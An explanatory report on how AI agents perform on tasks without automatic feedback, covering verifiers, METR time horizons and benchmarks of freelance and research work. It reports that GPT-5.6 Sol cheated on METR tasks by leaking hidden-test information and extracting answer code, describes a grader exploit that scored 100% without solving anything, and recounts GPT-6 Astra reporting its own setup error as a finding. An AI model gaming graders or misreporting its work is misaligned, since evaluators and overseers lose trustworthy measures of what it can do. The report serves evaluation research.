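# AI agents on tasks without automatic feedback or verification

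## What does it mean for a task to give no automatic feedback?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. In an agent, software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, running a program or searching the web, and adds each result to the model's input. The model then uses that result to choose the next action. The loop continues until the model outputs a signal that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or money. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines agents in much the same way and adds that they need "ground truth" from their surroundings at each step to assess their progress.

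The loop is useful because it lets the model correct itself. A coding agent that writes a faulty line can run the program, read the error message, change the line and run it again. In *Designing agentic loops*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes coding agents as brute-force tools for finding solutions. Brute force only works if the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one, which is often possible in programming because tests pass or fail. Automatic feedback is any signal like this that comes without human judgment and shows the agent, while it is still working, whether the work is right or at least improving.

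In many tasks, an agent can see what each action did but gets no automatic signal about whether its actions together produced a correct result. When an agent drafts a legal brief, for example, its searches return cases and its file saves, but neither shows whether the brief would persuade a judge.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. Their agents worked through simulated household chores, online shopping and other tasks with many steps. The agents saw the result of every action but weren't told whether each attempt had succeeded, and the researchers had them draw lessons from attempts that had failed. In a sample of lessons from the household chores, Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, mistook something that had helped cause the failure for good practice in 30% to 44% of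 its lessons. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 21%. When the researchers revealed whether the attempts had succeeded, the agents understood their failures better, but this helped them little on new tasks.

### Feedback, verification and reward

An agent receives automatic feedback while it works. Verification happens after the work is done, and rewards are used in training. The same set of tests can provide all three, so they are easy to confuse.

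A verifier is any procedure that decides whether finished work is correct. In software it is usually a set of tests, short programs that run part of the code on a known input and compare the output with the expected one. Mathematics has answer keys and proof checkers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds database lookups for factual questions and the final result for games. A verifier checks the result itself rather than the agent's account of it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) gives the example of an agent that announces at the end that it has booked a flight, when the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

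A reward is a number that a training program uses to adjust the model so that behaviour with high rewards becomes more likely. A verifiable reward is one that a verifier computes. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", gives a response a fixed reward if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, wrote that this method became a major new stage of training during 2025.

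A task can have any one of these signals without the others. A model that practises on mathematics problems gets a reward after each attempt, but during the attempt it sees only the problem, so the reward can only change how it behaves later. An agent that speeds up a slow program can time the program after every change, but nobody may have specified how fast it needs to be. A reward also doesn't require a verifier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's preferences between responses, usually through a second model trained to predict them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this method as still necessary for subjective tasks.

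Experiments can mislead when they mix these signals up. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) asks evaluators to keep training feedback separate from the information an agent has while it works, and warns about studies of self-correction that use the right answers to decide when a model should stop revising. Models sometimes change correct answers to wrong ones when they revise. Stopping a model as soon as it is right prevents this, so its score will overstate its ability to correct itself.

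### Properties of a useful signal

How much feedback helps a model depends on the kind of feedback. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5, attempt the same problems up to 20 times. On two coding benchmarks, the average score was 66.4% when the models were given only their own earlier attempts, 73.4% when they also criticised those attempts, and 75.0% when they were given results from public tests. A right-or-wrong verdict made more difference on mathematics and knowledge questions, where the average was 62.5% without feedback, 67.1% with self-criticism and 75.1% with the verdict. Tu and colleagues treat the verdict as an upper bound because it is often unavailable in real work.

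A task may provide feedback that an agent can't use freely. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, describes two tasks in which an agent must guess a hidden function and each probe of it is costly. These were among the hardest tasks of their length for the models of early 2025.

Even a good signal can be useless if it arrives too late. A software test may take seconds, but a new diet takes years to evaluate, an example the AI researcher Jason Wei gives in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. An agent that works for an afternoon can't use a result that arrives years later.

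The accuracy of feedback is harder to judge, since a wrong signal looks like a right one. Tests sometimes accept bad work. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) shows a machine-written repair to SymPy, a mathematics library, that passed the benchmark's tests but didn't raise an error that the developers' repair raises. Tests can also reject good work, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) found when it audited problems that models often failed in this well-known set of software tasks. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions.

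Many checks are also partial by design. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls checks that test only necessary conditions "one-sided". A format check, for example, can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Such gaps can do harm in training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive conditions under which a model's reward rises while its correctness falls, and they prove that the training data are in general not enough to detect the errors that the verifier accepts. False feedback also lowers performance while a model is working on a task, though perhaps less than one would expect. When Tu and colleagues gave models the same verdict regardless of the answer, scores fell by an average of 7.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 2.6% on a set of hard science questions.

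Feedback also varies in detail. A bare "fail" leaves the agent to guess what to change, whereas an error message with a line number narrows the search, and a score that reflects each small improvement lets the agent progress step by step. Wei lists such a graded score as one of five properties that make a task easy to train on, along with agreement on what a good solution is, fast checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, and low noise.

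Feedback is most useful when the agent can undo a failed attempt. A coding agent whose test fails can restore the old file and try something else, but an agent that learns of a mistake after emailing a customer can't take the email back. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on whether the agent could return to the starting state, whether a fairly weak human worker would be likely to make a permanent mistake in the first half of the job, and whether the agent could trace an effect to its own actions. Tracing effects is hard on a computer system that slows down at random, because a slowdown after a change may have nothing to do with the change. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wants training environments to be resettable too, so that a new attempt can always start.

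### Who can check the work

Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026) orders tasks by who can check them. The agent itself can easily and cheaply check tasks at the top. A trainer or evaluator can readily check tasks in the middle, but the agent cannot. Tasks at the bottom are hard to check because no cheap and reliable procedure exists, so a verdict takes expert judgment, a long wait or a lot of money.

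Greenblatt argues that checkability helps in two ways. An AI company can train its models on checkable tasks, and an agent that can run the check itself can keep improving its work for as long as the budget lasts. If only a grader can run the check, the company can still train on the task, but the agent can't use the check to improve its work. He suspects that most of the drop in performance occurs between tasks the agent can check and tasks only a grader can check. He estimates that on easily checked software work that needs few new ideas, agents can handle tasks around 20 times longer than on METR's standard set.

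A small bug can illustrate all three levels. Suppose a company's invoicing program leaves out customer purchases from the last day of the month.

In the easiest version, the agent receives the program with its tests, one of which enters a purchase on 31 January and checks that it appears on January's invoice. The agent runs the tests and this one fails, with an expected total of 120 and an actual total of 100. The agent changes a date comparison and runs everything again. Now the January test passes, but a February test fails because the purchase appears on both invoices. Another change fixes that. Before it stops, the agent knows that the reported fault is gone and that nothing else the tests cover has broken, but not whether the program handles cases the tests leave out, such as customers in other time zones.

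Now suppose that the company uses the new tests only for grading, as hidden tests, which run after the agent submits its work and which the agent never sees. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used coding benchmark, works this way. It contains 2,294 problem reports from 12 Python projects, all for problems that the developers had since fixed, changing the tests as part of the fix. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix. Its own fix must pass at least one test that the old code failed, plus a median of 51 others that check that existing functions still work.

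An agent fixing the invoicing bug can still run the program, reproduce the missing purchase, run the project's older tests and write a self-test, meaning a check of its own. These checks can show that the program now does what the agent thinks the report means, but not whether the grader reads the report the same way. If the hidden tests include a customer in Tokyo, whose month ends hours before the company's does, and the agent has not considered time zones, its own checks will pass and its submission will fail. The agent has to use its own confidence to decide when to stop. Whether that confidence matches its actual success rate (its calibration) is a separate question.

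*VerifierBench* (2026) gives agents a purer form of the same problem. They must write a verifier and can test drafts only on sample solutions they invent, some meant to pass and some meant to fail.

Sometimes the grader causes the mismatch. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where the tests required a script at a location that the instructions never gave. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) advises task writers to describe the desired result so fully that anyone who meets the description will pass, without revealing how the testing works. With such a description, a careful agent has all the information it needs and lacks only confirmation that its work is correct.

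Hidden tests are as good as visible ones for training a model. *UI-Mate* (2026), which builds practice tasks for agents that operate software through the screen, requires each verifier to return 0 at the starting state and 1 at a correct end state. The invoicing tests meet that requirement because they fail on the old code and pass on the developers' repair. A model could practise on thousands of such bugs and get better at anticipating time-zone problems without seeing a test.

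In the last version, the company keeps having invoicing bugs and asks the agent for a memo on whether to redesign the whole system. Before it finishes, the agent can check the memo's facts by counting past faults, measuring how much other code depends on the invoicing module and confirming that its cost figures add up. It cannot check whether the recommendation is right, and the grader can hardly do better. The company will follow only one course, so nobody will see how the alternative would have turned out. The costs will be spread over years and will depend as much on who does the work as on the advice. A trainer who wanted to reward good memos would have to judge them by how they look to a reader today.

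A task's subject doesn't determine its level, because people can do some of the checking in advance. Wei points out that a competition problem becomes trivial to check once somebody has written the answer key. Similarly, if an agent writing a replacement for an existing program has access to the original, it can give both programs the same input and compare the results, as many times as it needs. Greenblatt finds agents especially good at this kind of work.

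### Work that experts find hard to check

Having specialists grade the memo only partly solves the problem, because specialists disagree. Anthropic's standard for a good evaluation task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It warns that research reports may not meet this standard, because experts can disagree about whether a survey of a field is comprehensive and the facts that reports rely on keep changing. Bercovich tells benchmark authors to reject subjective tasks, such as "make this game more fun." When the outcome won't be known for years, an expert who grades the work now has to forecast it, so the grade depends on how accurate that forecast is.

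Many tasks with no single right answer are still easy to check. Many different repairs would fix the invoices, and one set of tests can accept them all. *AJ-Bench* (2026) includes web searches that ask for any few items that fit a description, such as three or five, and a grader can check each item against the description. Checking becomes harder when the criteria themselves are open. One redesign memo may prioritize low cost and another low risk, and both may be sound.

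Grading of this sort is slow and expensive. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. Those reviewers are about as well informed as graders can be, but this approach is hard to repeat on thousands of tasks. *VADE* (2026) says that AI has progressed less in law and finance than in more checkable fields, largely because legal and financial tasks are hard to verify. To address this, it generates open-ended analysis tasks whose reference answers can be verified without experts. Experts reviewed 186 of its finance tasks and judged that 93.5% met a high bar for faithful sourcing, correct answers and fair grading.

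## Why is most measured AI progress on tasks a computer can grade?

Most evidence of AI progress comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to one model after another. Programming and mathematics dominate these benchmarks for two reasons. First, automatic grading makes measurement cheap and repeatable, so researchers choose tasks that a program can grade and are less likely to notice improvements on other tasks. Second, AI companies train their models on such tasks and use them as targets, so models improve faster at them than at most other work.

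### Why benchmarks favour automatic grading

Measuring progress over several years requires a standard that stays the same. A test suite produces the same result for the same code in 2024 and in 2026. If expert panels did the grading and the later panel was more lenient, scores would rise even if the models hadn't improved. Wei observes that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has had agreed answers and checks that are fast, accurate and easy to run in bulk. He thinks benchmarks without these properties would struggle to catch on.

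Benchmarks for AI systems that do research also favor tasks a computer can grade. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of these systems, finds that the largest group of benchmarks tests machine-learning engineering, where the grade is a number such as accuracy on unseen data, rank in a competition or a score achieved within a time limit. No comparable number exists for the novelty of a research idea, so benchmarks of ideas use model judges, human ratings or a measure of how much an idea overlaps with earlier papers.

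Automatic grading still takes human work, but most of it comes at the start. Someone has to write the verifier and check that it is fair, and *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating verifiers, notes that most tasks from real-world use arrive without one. After 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench, 68.3% were removed. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder, and OpenAI's later audit still found flawed tests among them. Once a benchmark exists, though, anyone can run it on every new model for little more than the cost of computing.

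### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known curve of AI progress, from METR, plots each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* built the first version from 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person only seconds, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of programming, cybersecurity, machine-learning and reasoning tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench that take about eight hours each.

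METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For 21 tasks it used its researchers' estimates instead. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt. Where a task gave a range of scores, METR set a pass mark that represented human performance. It then fitted a curve to each agent's passes and failures:

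*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task and *h* is the agent's time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%. If β is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the agent has a 27% chance on a task twice as long as its horizon and a 73% chance on a task half as long as its horizon.

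The curve averages over tasks that vary a good deal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the original paper, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days.

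### What human grading would cost

METR now runs each model six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. If experts at that rate took an average of an hour to grade each run, grading a single model would cost about $50,000. Measuring how often graders disagree would require a second expert to grade every run, doubling the cost. Grading each new model once would take one expert about six months of full-time work.

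METR graded some work by hand, but on a much smaller scale. It took five issues from its own software and had the software's maintainers review each solution as they would a colleague's. A solution scored 0 if it needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before use, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults and 1 if it was ready to use. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a change is minor or trivial, and that judgment shifts the score by 0.5.

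The experiment also showed that the human time measured for a task depends on who does the work. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR therefore advises people to read a "two-hour task" as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

Very long tasks are expensive even when a program does the grading. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and he doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to attempt one. The shortage of long tasks makes recent estimates unstable. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In March, METR (2026)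 found that correcting a mistake in its statistical model lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Automatic scoring also restricted what METR could measure. According to the original paper, such scoring limits the form a solution can take, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgments. The tasks also involve no other agents, and few of them penalize a single mistake.

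### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that automatic scores can still need human judgment. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

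METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations, so the more than 20-fold difference between the lowest and highest estimates came from how METR treated these attempts.

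METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. Those scores also have weaknesses. *Veritas* reports an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks, because the official graders ran their tests in an environment the agent could alter.

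A grader can also pass a failed attempt when the agent wasn't trying to cheat. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared the graders of three web-browsing benchmarks with its own new verifier. The benchmarks' graders passed more than 20% of the attempts that the new verifier judged to be failures.

### Why models improve faster at checkable tasks

The other cause of the steep curves is training. In 2025 Wei argued that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He called this verifier's law. He reasons that a model learns most when training gives it many accurate verdicts quickly, so the law depends on five properties that he says make a task easy to train on, including agreement on what a good solution is and a graded score. Most benchmarks only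 pass or fail each answer, but Wei points out that averaging over many problems produces a graded score.

Karpathy's *Verifiability* (November 2025) made a similar argument by comparing AI with earlier computing. Ordinary software automated work that people could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping, while AI automates work that people can verify, because a model can practise it. Karpathy says that practice requires an environment that is resettable, efficient enough for the model to make many attempts, and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each attempt.

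Wei's conditions mostly concern checking the result, while Karpathy's also cover the opportunity to practise. The difference matters for a task like negotiating with a supplier, where the final price is easy to check but the company can't repeat the same negotiation thousands of times.

Developers also use automatic scores as targets outside training. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, gave a coding agent a script that ran the tests and measured the speed of Liquid, the company's software for generating web pages. The agent ran around 120 experiments and made the code 53% faster on the benchmarks, while 974 tests checked that the code still worked. An AI company can use a benchmark in the same way to decide which changes to a model to keep, but an improvement in the model's taste or tact would be much harder to notice.

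### Cases that verifiability explains badly

Progress on checkable tasks began well before companies made verifiable rewards a major part of training, which by Karpathy's account happened in 2025. METR's time-horizon estimates rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, and those models learned mainly by predicting text. The faster growth since 2023 fits the idea that verifiable rewards sped up progress, but more computing power and better agent software may also have contributed.

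Chess also fits Wei's law poorly. A program can check every move and the result of every game, so by that law language models should have been good at it early. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) recalled that they improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and attributed much of this to a large amount of chess data in GPT-4's training text. Models also miscounted the letters in "strawberry", although the answer is very easy to check. Karpathy now thinks models become strong at tasks that are "verifiable" and that "labs care" about, and he believes many checkable tasks remain untrained because they have little economic value.

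In an April 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy said that programming, besides being verifiable, is highly valuable to business customers, so AI companies assign the largest share of their staff to it. This makes it hard to tell how much of the progress in programming is due to verifiability. A field where work is harder to check might also have advanced quickly with the same investment.

Wei's law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", which makes it difficult to refute. If a checkable problem stays unsolved, a defender of the law can say that it wasn't possible for AI yet. A solution can be easy to check but hard to find. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but finding them may take impractically long. This difficulty also affects training, because a model that never succeeds gets a reward of zero every time and has nothing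 to learn from.

Work that a computer can't grade can also become gradable. Karpathy expects that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests using a panel of AI models to judge writing. *Veritas* generates verifiers automatically, and on four benchmarks its verdicts agreed more closely with the official ones than those of seven simpler systems did. But the official verdicts were based on running the agent's work, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks where no such verdict exists.

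### Mathematics and proof checkers

Mathematics meets these conditions unusually well, and progress there has been very fast. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of hard problems whose answers a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%.

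An answer key only works when somebody already knows the answer, and it can't detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. A proof checker has neither limitation, so it works equally well for problems that nobody has solved. The mathematician or model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results.

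In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof existed a day later. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs, also with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

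A reader who trusts the proof checker does not have to follow thousands of lines of proof. Someone must still read the formal statement and its definitions, because the checker would also accept a proof of a slightly different theorem. For a well-known conjecture, this is much less work than checking the whole argument.

Lean checks only the logic of a formal proof, not whether the result is new, important or understandable. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents of all kinds will come with checklists completed by language models, covering factual accuracy, logical consistency, novelty and readability.

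Choosing the problem also takes judgment. Mathematicians had posed the local smoothing conjecture and the VP versus VNP question decades before AI answered them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds the same division in AI research, where a program can check whether code runs and how well it scores, but no check shows which direction is worth pursuing. A system with a reliable grader could keep improving its score on "a question worth abandoning".

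### What rising scores imply for other work

Rising scores on checkable tasks are good evidence of progress on the checkable parts of a larger job. An agent that gets better at programming will probably also get better at counting past faults for the memo on redesigning the invoicing system. But its programming scores are much weaker evidence about whether the memo's recommendation will be right.

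METR's original paper offers some evidence that the trend also holds for messier tasks. METR rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and changing surroundings. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. None of the tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Every task was also graded automatically, so the comparison could not show how agents do on tasks without automatic grading.

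The level of performance carries over less well. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies may define tasks and success differently from METR, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

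Even among measured tasks, equal steps on the curve are not equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

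METR has begun to measure less tidy work. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where the work requires judgment. Lee expects that the gap between what researchers can measure and what people care about will grow as tasks stretch to weeks or months, partly because people already struggle to judge human work of that kind.

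## How much worse are agents at work that is hard to check?

Agents finish weeks' worth of human work on some software projects that give constant feedback. But the best agents of late 2026 still fall short of what one employer expects of its staff on ordinary office tasks that people grade by hand. The gap can't be summarized in one number, because easily checked work also tends to need fewer new ideas, resemble training tasks more closely and have a simpler standard of success.

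### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*MirrorCode*, a 2026 benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, gives agents almost ideal feedback. In each task, the agent must rewrite a whole command-line program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The 25 programs include compression tools, cryptography and bioinformatics software. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run. Epoch AI grades the result with hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly on every one.

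While it works, the agent can use a tool that scores its code on the visible tests. Researchers call this oracle feedback, because the results come from the grader's own tests. Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing a table of expected outputs. The hidden tests still leave little uncertainty, since the agent can run the original program on any input and see the correct output, so it only has to think of the right inputs.

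One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. At the $50 an hour that METR pays programmers, the human work would cost between $4,000 and $34,000. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command, but under the benchmark's strict rule gotree still counts as unsolved.

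MirrorCode also gives agents a far larger budget of time and money than most benchmarks. Many coding benchmarks cost $1 to $10 per task, whereas one attempt at one of MirrorCode's largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Some of the difference in results between MirrorCode and other benchmarks may therefore come from the budget, although agents still can't rebuild all the programs.

### An estimated 20-fold gap

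In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that agents' 50% time horizons are 20 times as long on fairly routine software tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks. He wrote that he had previously expected a ratio of about 4, and that a ratio well above 100 is plausible.

Greenblatt's explanation is that the agent first builds a test suite for the job, then improves its solution against those tests until the budget runs out. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. The tests may also be wrong, so several AIs can write them separately or improve them as the work goes on. An agent that keeps finding and fixing its mistakes can, in principle, complete tasks of any length. On many other tasks, Greenblatt says, agents make poor decisions and have trouble recognising them.

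Multiplying METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model when Greenblatt was writing, by the ratio gives 240 hours, or six working weeks. Using the ends of METR's uncertainty range instead would give two and a half weeks and about eight months. Greenblatt himself estimated the horizon on these tasks, as of March 2026, at between a month and several years. He expects a much shorter horizon at a 90% success rate.

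He also thinks agents' time horizon is two to three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's tasks. With the same 12-hour starting point, this gives a horizon of four to six hours, 40 to 60 times shorter than on the easily checked tasks.

These figures are Greenblatt's informed judgment, based on demonstrations by others and on his own trials. The trials included two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. He estimated that his agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities. Measuring a time horizon would require success rates on many tasks of known length, and nobody has timed people on projects that long.

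### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

The same work can score very differently under different grading standards. In 2025, METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real issues from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue. METR's *Research Update* reports that the agent passed the maintainers' tests, which it had never seen, 38% of the time. The researchers also reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none that was "mergeable", meaning that the project could adopt it without substantial extra work.

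Four of those 15 solutions had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or typing problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one usable, about a third of the average time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job.

The drop from 38% to zero shows how much the tests left out, not how much worse agents do without feedback, because the agent had the same feedback under both methods of grading. Some of the missing requirements were easy to check, such as correct formatting, which a program can check in seconds. The sample was also small. If 18% of such solutions were mergeable, a set of 15 would still contain none about one time in 20. The reviewers weren't the maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

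Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, but in 2026 Greenblatt found that the code from his two large projects was still low quality. He thought methods he had developed since would make it mostly acceptable.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI took real paid projects from online freelance platforms and gave them to agents. An agent succeeds when its result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The agent can open the files it has made, but it gets no signal about whether a client would accept them.

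At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects (Tech Brew, 2025). Six months later, the best result was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Scores then rose quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

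The best agent therefore still fails on most of the projects, but the success rate grew more than 16-fold in about 13 months. This suggests that agents can improve substantially even where no program can grade the result. Greenblatt wrote in April that agents' taste and judgment were improving much more slowly than their general abilities. He may still be right about the most open-ended work, since these results come from freelance projects, which include a description of what the client wants.

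OpenAI's GDPval also compares models with professionals. Experts judge whether a model's work or a person's work is better, without knowing which is which. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, so the model's 21% on freelance projects can't be compared with a GDPval score.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks for Epoch AI. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful in practice. But they consider the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that agents could take over a whole profession.

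### Work at a research organisation

Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

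The graders used a rubric, a written list of criteria, based on what Epoch AI expects from its employees. A score of 100% would mean that the organisation could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria first. If an employee had submitted work of that quality, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back on every task.

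In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

The task selection makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. If an evaluation drops tasks once models can do them, only tasks that models fail will remain.

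The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. One of their failures suggests that missing feedback was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The missing answers were a clear sign that something was wrong with the set-up, but the agent reported them as an important finding about the models.

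### Research with a metric

If feedback is what matters, agents should do well on research that produces a reliable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe agents at Anthropic that looked for ways to reduce ten undesirable behaviours in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team could measure each behaviour, and the agents reduced all ten. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Models are much weaker at judging which research proposals are promising.

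Agents can fall short even when they have a metric. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test called InnovationEval, in which agents tried to invent a new training technique for AI models. The goal was to match the improvement from a technique in a recent human-written paper that the agents had never seen. They could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of that improvement.

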